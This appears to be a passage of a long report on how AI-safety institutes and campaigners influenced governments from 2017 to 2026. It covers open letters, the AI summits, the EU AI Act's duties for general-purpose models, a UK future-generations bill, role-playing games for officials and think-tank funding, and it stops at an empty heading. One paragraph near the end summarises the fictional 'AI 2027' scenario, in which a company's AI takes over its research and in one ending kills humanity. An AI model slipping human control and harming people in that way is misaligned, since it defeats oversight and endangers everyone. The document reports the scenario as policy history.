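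California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles in a 2018 resolution. The resolution is evidence that FLI's work reached lawmakers, but it imposed no duties on anyone. The principles were easy to endorse partly because the 90% rule had removed anything a large minority might have resisted.

### Three demands, 2023–2025

FLI published its best-known letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also called for new regulators and for companies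 to be liable for harm caused by AI.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the letter, as did Russell, Musk and eventually more than 31,000 others. No leading company paused, and Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman did sign this one, as did Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. The statement contained no proposal, which is presumably why the heads of three competing companies could agree on it. It was also far more useful to ministers than the pause letter, because nobody could dismiss the signatories as outsiders who wanted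 to stop the industry.

In October 2025 FLI went much further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and control it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

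Company leaders had signed the statements that asked little of them and avoided the ones that would have stopped their work. This pattern weakened in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). The framework would also bind competitors, so a company could support it without agreeing to fall behind.

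### Britain in 2023

The British government moved from promoting AI to organising a summit on its dangers in about ten weeks. These were the main steps:

| Month | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The government published a white paper on AI that favoured innovation and proposed no new regulator. |
| April | It promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. |
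| May | On the 24th, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. |
| June | Sunak announced a summit on AI safety on the 7th. On the 18th the government named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. |
| July | Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. |
| August | The government chose Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, as the summit's venue. |
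| September | The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce and named its first advisers and research partners. |
| October | In a speech on the 26th, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute. |
| November | The summit took place on the 1st and 2nd, and the taskforce became the institute. |

The change in the taskforce's purpose is the most useful evidence that ministers were influenced. In April the government mainly wanted Britain to build capability in foundation models and use them safely across the economy. By September the taskforce was concentrating on the risks of the most advanced systems.

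Part of the institutes' role is documented. In his October speech, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full, so it certainly reached him and gave him a way to justify the new institute. The Center and the evaluation team that later became METR were among the taskforce's first partners. The summit's guest list included FLI, the Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of FHI.

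However, Sunak already knew of the idea before the statement came out. The government's account of his meeting with the company heads six days earlier mentioned "existential threats". There is therefore better evidence that the company heads had his attention in May than that any institute did, although the institutes had helped shape some of those company heads' beliefs.

The argument that the pause letter influenced policy depends largely on timing. The letter appeared two months before the meeting, but GPT-4 came out around the same time, and Hinton left Google in early May and began warning the public about AI. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology. Any of these could have opened the policy window, and the dates alone can't show which mattered most.

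Appointments are almost as hard to interpret. Hogarth had written in April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI", and he had invested in Anthropic. Jade Leung, who joined the taskforce that autumn, had worked at FHI and OpenAI. The government clearly wanted people who took extreme risks seriously. Such people may already have persuaded officials, or officials may have made up their minds first and then looked for suitable staff. The new staff could then influence what the government did next, so the appointments are better evidence about the institute's work than about the decision to create it.

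### What the summits commit anyone to

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would cooperate on understanding that risk. Getting both the United States and China to sign was an achievement, but the declaration created no rules. Several companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release, but the new British institute needed the companies' cooperation to run tests and could not block a release. The White House had issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and FLI was lobbying over the EU's AI Act at the same time.

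| Meeting | Who agreed | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study the risks together and keep meeting |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies | To publish safety frameworks, including the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, but not the US or UK | To support general principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
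| New York, September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding; they called on companies and governments to act |
| Paris, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | To disclose risks, share warnings and build ways to shut models down |

The Seoul summit produced the most visible change in what companies did. Companies agreed there to publish, by the Paris meeting of February 2025, frameworks saying which dangerous capabilities would require stronger protections. The idea came largely from METR's predecessor, which had worked on it with AI companies in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted such policies in September and December of that year, before the summit, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the Paris deadline. The proposal can therefore be traced from an outside group, through a summit, to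 the policies of these three companies. The companies still wrote their own limits and could change them.

Safety was no longer the top priority at the Paris summit, which the organisers called the AI Action Summit. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. India's summit in February 2026 put more weight on development and access to AI.

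Safety returned to the agenda after the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. The wording is cautious, and the text does not oblige the signatories to explore such an institution.

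FLI welcomed such calls but wanted much more. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called for governments to license AI systems before companies develop them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself. He counted 22 countries behind the leaders' call, but the list has 22 names, two of them Finnish and one from the European Commission. The leaders shared FLI's concern about control and its interest in testing but did not adopt its proposals for licences, criminal liability or a halt.

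Two days later Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). China's ambassador warned against technological cliques. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make controlling AI a central subject when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

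The Paris Call of 9 November went into more detail. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside evaluation is weaker. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must fit existing arrangements, so a company could probably keep it without changing anything.

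Governments agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings and to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The signatories would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch list has nine of each. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

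The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits earlier official efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the Nordic leaders' call, but none of FLI's letters. Diplomats usually cite other diplomats, so the omission says little about whether the letters had influence. The signatories did list "model misalignment, including loss of control" among the risks, language that the institutes had used for years before governments adopted it. Company leaders who signed the declaration had been using it too.

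On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline gives campaigners a date to hold governments to. But a secretary-general can't make states negotiate, and the United States had rejected a new global structure two months before.

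### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics had objected to the emphasis on extinction since at least the Bletchley summit. That week the US vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, took this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety, which concerned humanity in general and left out the people AI was already harming. A writer at Flux suspected that company leaders warn of a hypothetical catastrophe because doing so requires them to give up far less than dealing with the damage their products do now.

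The objection assumes that attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

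People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate problems, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than about extinction. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments were large enough to take the absence of an effect seriously. Suppose that each had 3,600 participants, divided equally among the three kinds of headline. Measured in standard deviations of the answers, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about

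$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{1200}+\frac{1}{1200}}\approx 0.08$$

A distraction effect much larger than that would probably have been visible. The researchers also do not seem to have favoured the result they found. Hoes referred dismissively to "sci-fi doom" when announcing it online, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes this as a sign that any bias ran against that result.

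But reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage, and readers can worry about two risks at once more easily than a government can legislate on both. A summit has a limited number of sessions, and an official who spends the morning on loss of control can't spend it on biased hiring software. Crowding out could therefore happen in ministries even if it never happens among the public. Hoes and Gilardi did not study officials, so their result answers only part of Harris's objection.

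Warnings of extinction may also have done less to mobilise people than either side assumed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection between the story and their own lives. Their message tests supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The team came from communication and policy organisations, so they had a professional interest in the answer, but recent campaigns take a similar approach. Teachers' and actors' unions and Christian groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an FLI project. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers, calls for a global slowdown and warns of scams and deepfakes as well as the danger to humanity.

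In October 2025 FLI reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. Politicians can infer from such a poll that regulation is unlikely to be unpopular in principle, but not how many people would change their vote over it. Nor does the poll measure how officials spend their time. Less than a year later, the American government told the Security Council that it opposed new global controls. To find out whether extinction warnings displaced other work, researchers would need to compare ministers' diaries, budgets and bills from before and after spring 2023. They would also need to allow for the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier, which had drawn attention to every kind of AI risk.

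## Advising parliaments, ministries and international bodies, 2017–2026

Getting extreme risks into a government's plans is slower work than publishing an open letter, which ministers can easily ignore. Much of that work is with clerks and civil servants, and CSER tried to turn its experience of it into a method. For their 2021 guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues interviewed six of the centre's researchers and a science-policy broker (someone who introduces academics to officials) and wrote up six case studies. They also surveyed nine researchers, held a two-hour focus group with 26, and interviewed a policymaker for the guide's more general advice.

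### CSER's six routes

| Route | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Evidence on AI for the House of Lords | Answered an open call, drafted together in a shared document, cut the text to bullet points, and gave each follow-up question to one specialist |
| A bill | Wrote a briefing paper, kept a database of parliamentarians and their interests, found allies and campaign money, then used Parliament's drafting help |
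| Foresight for international organisations | Reviewed possible methods, designed a system with the organisation's staff, and coached them through its first use |
| A cross-party group in Parliament | Wrote a short paper, approached MPs by email and at their constituency surgeries, and registered the group |
| Advice to the Cabinet Office | Got an invitation, often through a broker, and presented well-supported recommendations from a script |
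| The Biological Weapons Convention | Found a gap in the negotiations, asked an insider what was achievable, held a private workshop, and submitted a report |

Rios Rojas and colleagues chose these cases because they had succeeded. Without a comparable set of failures, nobody can tell which steps mattered, because a researcher whose proposal failed may also have kept a database and avoided improvising.

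Of the 51 partners the researchers listed, 12 came from British government and politics, ten were international organisations and eight were foreign governments or official bodies. The civil society entries include the parliamentary group that CSER had helped to create, so the list is better evidence of whom the researchers knew than of how many outsiders had approached them.

According to the guide, officials often welcome probabilities, but researchers should check that officials have understood them and say plainly when a figure is an estimate that did not come from quantitative analysis. This advice matters a great deal for existential risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord of FHI put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, which he presented as his own judgement. An official who listed that figure beside the measured frequency of floods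 would be treating a judgement as equivalent to a measurement.

Other tips are more about political tactics, such as concentrating on a few MPs, suggesting what to cut when asking for money, and showing politicians that a proposal will not lose them votes. This advice is sensible, but it also encourages researchers to favour proposals that require little of anyone.

CSER's staff named several drawbacks of policy work. It took time from research, and officials sometimes never used the advice. Job and fellowship applications had a section for peer-reviewed papers but none for policy work. Staff also had trouble tracing their impact, partly because the centre's spreadsheet of policy engagements had no column for the final outcome. Rios Rojas and colleagues suggested adding one.

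They also wanted colleagues to discuss where "science advocacy" ended and "lobbying" began, which the centre had not settled. The University of Cambridge credited CSER's "research and lobbying activity" in its submission to the national research assessment, while the parliamentary group that CSER supported insisted it was not a lobby group.

### From a paper to a bill

That group has the fullest record of the six routes. It began with a paper by Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*. Natalie Jones was then a doctoral student at Cambridge and a CSER affiliate. She and her co-authors compared six countries' institutions that were supposed to represent people not yet born.

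The public bodies with the strongest powers to represent future generations did not last. Hungary's commissioner took on more than 200 substantive cases a year and could call for an end to environmentally damaging activities, with police backing, but a new government scaled back the office after about four years. Israel's commission, which could veto legislation, lasted from 2001 to 2006. Finland's Committee for the Future has almost no formal power but has been running since 1993.

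Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians abolish institutions strong enough to protect future generations and tolerate those too weak to do so. They deliberately made weak proposals because they thought a small step was better than none. The first of their seven recommendations was an all-party parliamentary group, an informal club of MPs and peers that Parliament registers but gives no powers or money. Forming one took only ten interested parliamentarians. They hoped it might eventually lead to a joint committee of both Houses that would check every government bill for its effects on future generations.

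The route from there to a bill took about four years:

1. In October 2017, while the paper was still a pre-print, Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations with CSER's help. It launched in January 2018, and CSER hosted its secretariat.
2. By March 2019 it had 23 members, few of whom came to its events. Grants then paid Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon to share one full-time job running it. According to the 2020 impact report of the APPG for Future Generations, the next 15 months cost about £38,000.
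3. Lord Bird, who founded the Big Issue, a magazine sold by homeless people, became co-chair in February 2019. He visited CSER on 1 March to discuss a campaign and a bill.
4. The secretariat and CSER's researchers advised Bird's office on the draft. The Green peer Jenny Jones introduced the first version in October 2019, but a general election ended the session, as Big Issue's *Lord Bird has reintroduced his Future Generations Bill* explains. Bird started again in January 2020.
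5. On 4 February 2022 the House of Lords passed a later version and sent it to the Commons.

The 2020 bill would have created a commissioner for future generations, made public bodies set wellbeing objectives and assess their effects on future generations, and required companies to consider their impact on the country's wellbeing. The long title of the UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) drops the duty on companies and adds a public consultation, a report on future trends and a new duty for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster. Both versions included the joint committee that Jones and colleagues had wanted.

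The bill lapsed when the session ended before the Commons had completed its stages. Bird had warned peers that it might be "kicked into the long grass" because the government would not find time for it. He introduced it again in the 2022–23 session, but it lapsed again.

### Would the group and the bill exist without CSER?

Cambridge told the research assessors that neither would have come about without CSER's research, and supplied a testimonial for each. The evidence for the group is strong. Its coordinator wrote that it "would not exist" without that research. The coordinator was not neutral, but an outside charity, the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, gave a similar account at the time. Its *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) traced the group "in large part" to the centre's paper. The recommendation also came before the group, and Jones then helped to set it up.

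The second testimonial supports Cambridge's claim about the bill and came from Bird, who had made the decision. Cambridge had no testimony from a decision-maker for its claims about Finland or OpenAI. But Bird described the bill's origins differently in Parliament. In Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), he told peers that it was "based very much on the Welsh Bill", meaning the Act Wales had passed in 2015. Two years later, in Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), he called it an imitation of that Act. He thanked the parliamentary group, its steering committee and his own office, but did not name CSER.

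Bird's statements are compatible, and a scoring method that Hilton used for the group helps to explain why. Hilton gave each result two percentages. The first, which he called attribution, is an organisation's share of all the outside work behind a decision, so the shares of everyone involved add up to 100%. The second, the counterfactual, is the chance that the decision would not have happened without that organisation, and these chances can add up to far more than 100%. If the bill would have failed without a Welsh model, without a determined peer or without researchers to help with the draft, each of the three would have a counterfactual score of 100%. An equal division of the credit would give each an attribution of about 33%.

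But CSER's claim holds only if nobody else was ready to do its part, which is doubtful. Bird was already planning a bill by March 2019, according to the group's own impact report. FDSD's *The Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022) says the foundation also helped draft it. CSER probably brought the bill forward and influenced its contents, but Bird had entered the Lords to prevent poverty and had a working Welsh law to copy, so he might well have produced one anyway.

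The group was fragile. Hilton, who posts online as weeatquince, reports in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025) that it had grown to 100 members by January 2021, but by 2023 Baylon was its only full-time worker. In early 2024 she left for the United States to care for her family. The group had no money to hire cover, and in March it was dropped from Parliament's register. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. That December, its inquiry into long-term policymaking, launched in 2019, was still unpublished despite many interviews and a nearly final draft.

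Hilton also went back to the successes he had once reported and marked most of them down:

| Result | Importance | Group's share of the work | Chance it would not have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Lords committee on risk, and a government promise to review risk assessment | Medium, previously high | 50% | 67% |
| A Scottish plan for a future generations commissioner | Low, previously medium | 45%, previously 95% | 95% |

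These are one participant's guesses, but very few institutes publish such figures, let alone lower them five years later. The Scottish share fell because other organisations had kept up the pressure after 2021, though a commissioner still looked unlikely at the end of 2025.

### What the pandemic opened

The Lords committee was the group's most important result, and the pandemic led to it. In 2019 the group had competed with Brexit for attention and, by its own account, had almost no impact. In spring 2020 Martin Rees, supported by 16 other members, asked the Lords for a special inquiry into how Britain assesses and prepares for risks, and the Lords agreed in April. Oxford researchers had considered a similar inquiry around 2014 but had no such champion.

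This is a fairly clear case of what Kingdon calls a policy window, because the pandemic supplied the problem and Rees's group had a proposal ready. The group thought nobody else was asking for a general inquiry into risk management, since most people were concentrating on pandemics. But Rees was well known and already sat in the Lords, so it is hard to separate the secretariat's contribution from his. Giving What We Can, which encourages charitable giving, told donors that the group had "created" the committee. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, wrote more accurately that the group had supported Rees's call for one.

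Other institutes took the same opportunity. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran Alpenglow, a small London organisation that introduced researchers to officials and later became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In June 2021 the organisation published *Future Proof*, a plan for making Britain more resilient to extreme risks. Mercer and Dannreuther wrote it with Ord and eight others, including Hilton, Haydn Belfield of CSER, and Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who worked on AI governance.

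The report recommended specific changes that a government could make without accepting any theory about humanity's future. One was to appoint a chief risk officer, with an office to check how well departments managed their risks. Others dealt with biosecurity and with keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Sandberg recorded that the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

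In December 2021 the Lords committee recommended a chief resilience officer with their own office, a proposal very similar to the one in *Future Proof*. The government later appointed a head of resilience but gave the post no statutory powers. The idea therefore passed from a think tank to a committee and then, in weaker form, into government. Because several people advised at more than one stage, the idea is easy to trace, but it is hard to say how much credit each body deserves.

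Hilton's retrospective also reports that the government now relies less on a single "reasonable worst case" for each risk and assesses some risks over five years instead of two. The parliamentary group had demanded both changes. But the Cabinet Office was already looking five years ahead in 2008, so part of the reform restored an earlier practice. Rules on public spending had not changed, and the public risk register still left out very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcano eruption.

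Official language changed more than official structures did. In September 2021 eight CSER researchers answered the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on a national resilience strategy. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke et al., 2021), they praised the government for treating existential risks as a separate category and asked it to include them in the strategy's opening vision. They also welcomed a line in the new National AI Strategy, published five days earlier, which promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. No ordinary department would have used that phrase ten years before, and it almost certainly came from the researchers' field. However, the AI strategy committed the government only to assessing the risk.

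Secondments may have mattered more than any of these documents. Sandberg mentioned that several junior FHI researchers spent time in government advising on technology policy. A secondee can change a draft before a minister sees it, which someone making a submission from outside cannot do. But civil servants' drafts are confidential and usually anonymous, so outsiders are less able to check the effects of secondments than those of any other route.

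### Future generations at the United Nations

The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021, which was rare publicity for a philosopher of existential risk. Johnson borrowed an image of humanity as a reckless teenager for a speech about climate change, weeks before Britain hosted a climate summit, but he did not take up Ord's priorities. *The Precipice* had put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 from climate change and about one in ten from AI.

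Ord's advice to the UN itself probably had more effect. He contributed to the 2020 *Human Development Report* and advised the Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. In September 2021 António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals to reform international cooperation. It called for better work on identifying "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", a regular UN report on global risks, a special envoy for future generations and a declaration on their interests.

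Much of this had a longer history at the UN. UNESCO had adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and a Secretary-General's report of 2013 had discussed a high commissioner to represent them, so Ord can't have introduced the UN to the subject. The idea that some risks could end human history and deserve their own category was newer, and it is the part closest to his work. The wording is consistent with his influence, but other advisers were using the same terms, and the pandemic had increased general interest in rare disasters.

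Diplomats from Jamaica and the Netherlands then led the negotiations on the declaration. Member states adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future.

| Proposal in 2021 | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A declaration on future generations | Adopted, without legal force |
| A special envoy | Governments noted the proposal but did not create the post themselves |
| Regular follow-up | A high-level meeting in the General Assembly's session of 2028–29 |
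| More attention to existential risk | The Pact warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" |

The declaration commits governments to taking account of future generations, but gives nobody the power to object on their behalf. States accepted the principle and the meeting, but were much less willing to accept an official who might criticise them. This resembles the pattern Jones and colleagues described.

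### Bringing general-purpose AI under European law

CSER claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. As evidence, it provided a copy of its advice to the Commission, which shows that it gave advice but not that the advice affected the paper. FLI's later campaign over the EU's AI Act is better documented, because FLI made a specific request and successive drafts of the Act show what happened to it.

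The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for choosing job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not. This left a gap for large language models, which have no single purpose. A company could build one, sell access to it and leave the legal duties to whichever small firm turned it into a recruitment tool, even though that firm could not inspect the training data or fix the model.

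FLI pointed this out in its comments on the proposal in August 2021. It wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and to require their developers to assess risks across possible uses. It also wanted to widen the ban on manipulation, which the Commission had limited to "subliminal" techniques and certain kinds of exploitation.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific duties |
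| November 2021 | Draft from Slovenia, then chairing the Council | Named for the first time, but mostly exempt |
| December 2022 | Position of the member states | Some duties if the system could serve a high-risk use, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Position of the European Parliament | Duties for developers of foundation models, whatever the use |
| 2024 | Final Act | Basic duties for all such models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk" |

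Google and Microsoft argued that responsibility should lie mainly with the businesses that use a system for risky purposes. OpenAI told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though customers might use it in high-risk ways. The sharpest resistance came late, in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties for foundation models. They did so after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, which feared that the rules would stop them from catching up with American rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on principle that governments should regulate applications and leave research and development alone.

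FLI's many allies on general-purpose AI included some who disagreed with it on most other issues. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute in New York and more than 50 experts urged the EU to keep general-purpose AI in the Act. One of the experts was Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of FLI's pause letter, who worried more about discrimination and exploited workers than about extinction. An association of small European technology firms also wanted the Act to place duties on large developers, because its members would otherwise have to meet them.

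Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for many open-source models. A model with systemic risk must also undergo testing, and its provider must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes such risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for language models is

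$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of 70 billion parameters takes about $6.3\times10^{24}$ operations and stays under the line. One of 400 billion takes about $3.6\times10^{25}$ and crosses it. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the effort that went into a model, and a smaller model may be just as dangerous if its developers train it cleverly. The Commission can therefore add models below the line, and a provider above it can argue that its model is safe.

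FLI got much of what it had asked for, including a ban that covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. It had made its request more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had used a large language model. That timing is fairly strong evidence that FLI helped to put the issue on the agenda. The evidence that it secured the final text is much weaker, because by 2023 members of the European Parliament knew about general-purpose systems from ChatGPT, and a broad coalition wanted to regulate them.

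The Act left the details to a code of practice, which gave outside experts another way to influence the rules. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups, and Anderljung, of the *Future Proof* team, was a vice-chair of another. When the code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The duties covered by the code began in August 2025, with fines scheduled from August 2026.

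### Games and scenarios for officials

Shahar Avin of CSER developed *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about an AI race, with Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others. The game can put officials under some of the pressure they would only imagine when reading a briefing. Its players have also included researchers and company staff.

A session takes several hours. Teams of players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. Each turn, they spend limited resources on research that moves them along a tree of technologies towards very powerful AI. They also choose other actions, some public and some secret, and can negotiate, steal a rival's work, pass laws or pay for safety research. A facilitator decides the outcomes, partly by rolling dice, and introduces unexpected events. Afterwards everyone discusses why they acted as they did.

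In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Teams tended to race, even when the players understood the danger. They often made international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and theft of AI models repeatedly caused instability. Good outcomes usually needed cooperation between governments and companies.

These results are weaker evidence about the world than they may seem to someone who has just lost a game, because the designers decided how fast the technology would advance, how much safety research would cost and which teams would exist. If the rules reward racing, players will race. Wack's scenarios at Shell had the same limitation, and he too cared more about changing how managers saw their situation than about predicting it.

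Nobody has shown that taking part in such a game led any official to decide differently, and it would be hard to show. People who give up a day to play are probably interested already, and a questionnaire at the end measures only how they feel at that point. If an official supports testing AI models months later, the idea may have come from the game, the news or a colleague. The confidentiality rule that persuades officials to take part also stops facilitators from following them up in public.

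A trial like the one with the Brazilian mayors is possible in principle. Organisers with too few places could draw lots among 80 interested officials, invite half, and check a year later who had, for example, commissioned a plan for an AI emergency. But if about half would have done so anyway, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{40}\right)}\approx 0.22$$

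or 22 percentage points. Only a very large effect would be visible, and few governments have 80 officials whose decisions on AI matter.

Institutes can reach a wider audience by publishing scenarios. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over concerns about safety, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They held about 25 tabletop exercises beforehand and took comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. It has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, though a handful of people end up with enormous power.

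Unlike Shell's planners, Kokotajlo and his colleagues put dates and numbers on events, which made their story vivid but also easy to attack. Critics found that one of the team's forecasting models produced explosive growth almost regardless of the figures entered. The team accepted some of the criticism and revised its models. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 more likely than 2027, so the title presented a possible date as the expected one. This probably helped the scenario spread, but at some risk to the credibility that Rios Rojas and colleagues had advised researchers to protect.

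In May 2025 the US vice president, J. D. Vance, told an interviewer that he had read AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on regardless. He was treating the race that AI 2027 had warned about as a reason to doubt that America could stop.

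## Donor-funded experts in Washington, 2019–2026

American officials who want to understand AI are more likely to ask their staff than to read a scenario. From 2019, Open Philanthropy funded many of the people they could ask. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

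### A think tank at Georgetown

In 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy expected governments to make more and more decisions about AI, and it thought national security officials cared too much about staying technologically ahead. A country that is ahead can still suffer an accident or start an arms race. Open Philanthropy wanted advisers who took these dangers seriously and whom security officials already respected.

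CSET planned to study technology abroad, write briefings with practical options, and prepare its staff and students for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding CSET along with its doubts. It thought researchers understood so little about advanced AI that useful advice might not be possible yet. It also worried that CSET might draw so much attention to AI as a security problem that governments would regulate AI too early. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

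He left for the White House in March 2021, but CSET's donor continued to fund it. A third round of $42 million took CSET's total funding past $100 million and was enough to last through 2025, according to CSET.

### Money for RAND

Matheny became president of RAND in 2022, and Open Philanthropy began to support his work there too. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny could spend as he chose. He used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. In October, the month President Biden issued his executive order on AI, RAND received another $10.5 million. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), part of this went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Open Philanthropy lists three later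 gifts of $2.5 million, $5 million and $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) records another $2.5 million in May 2025. The six gifts total $32 million.

Unlike RAND's old Air Force contracts, discretionary gifts let Matheny study a subject before any agency asked for it, so RAND could have advice ready when the White House wanted it. The gifts also gave Open Philanthropy an unusual kind of influence, because it had picked someone whose judgement it trusted and had little need to tell him what to study.

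### How someone becomes a Horizon fellow

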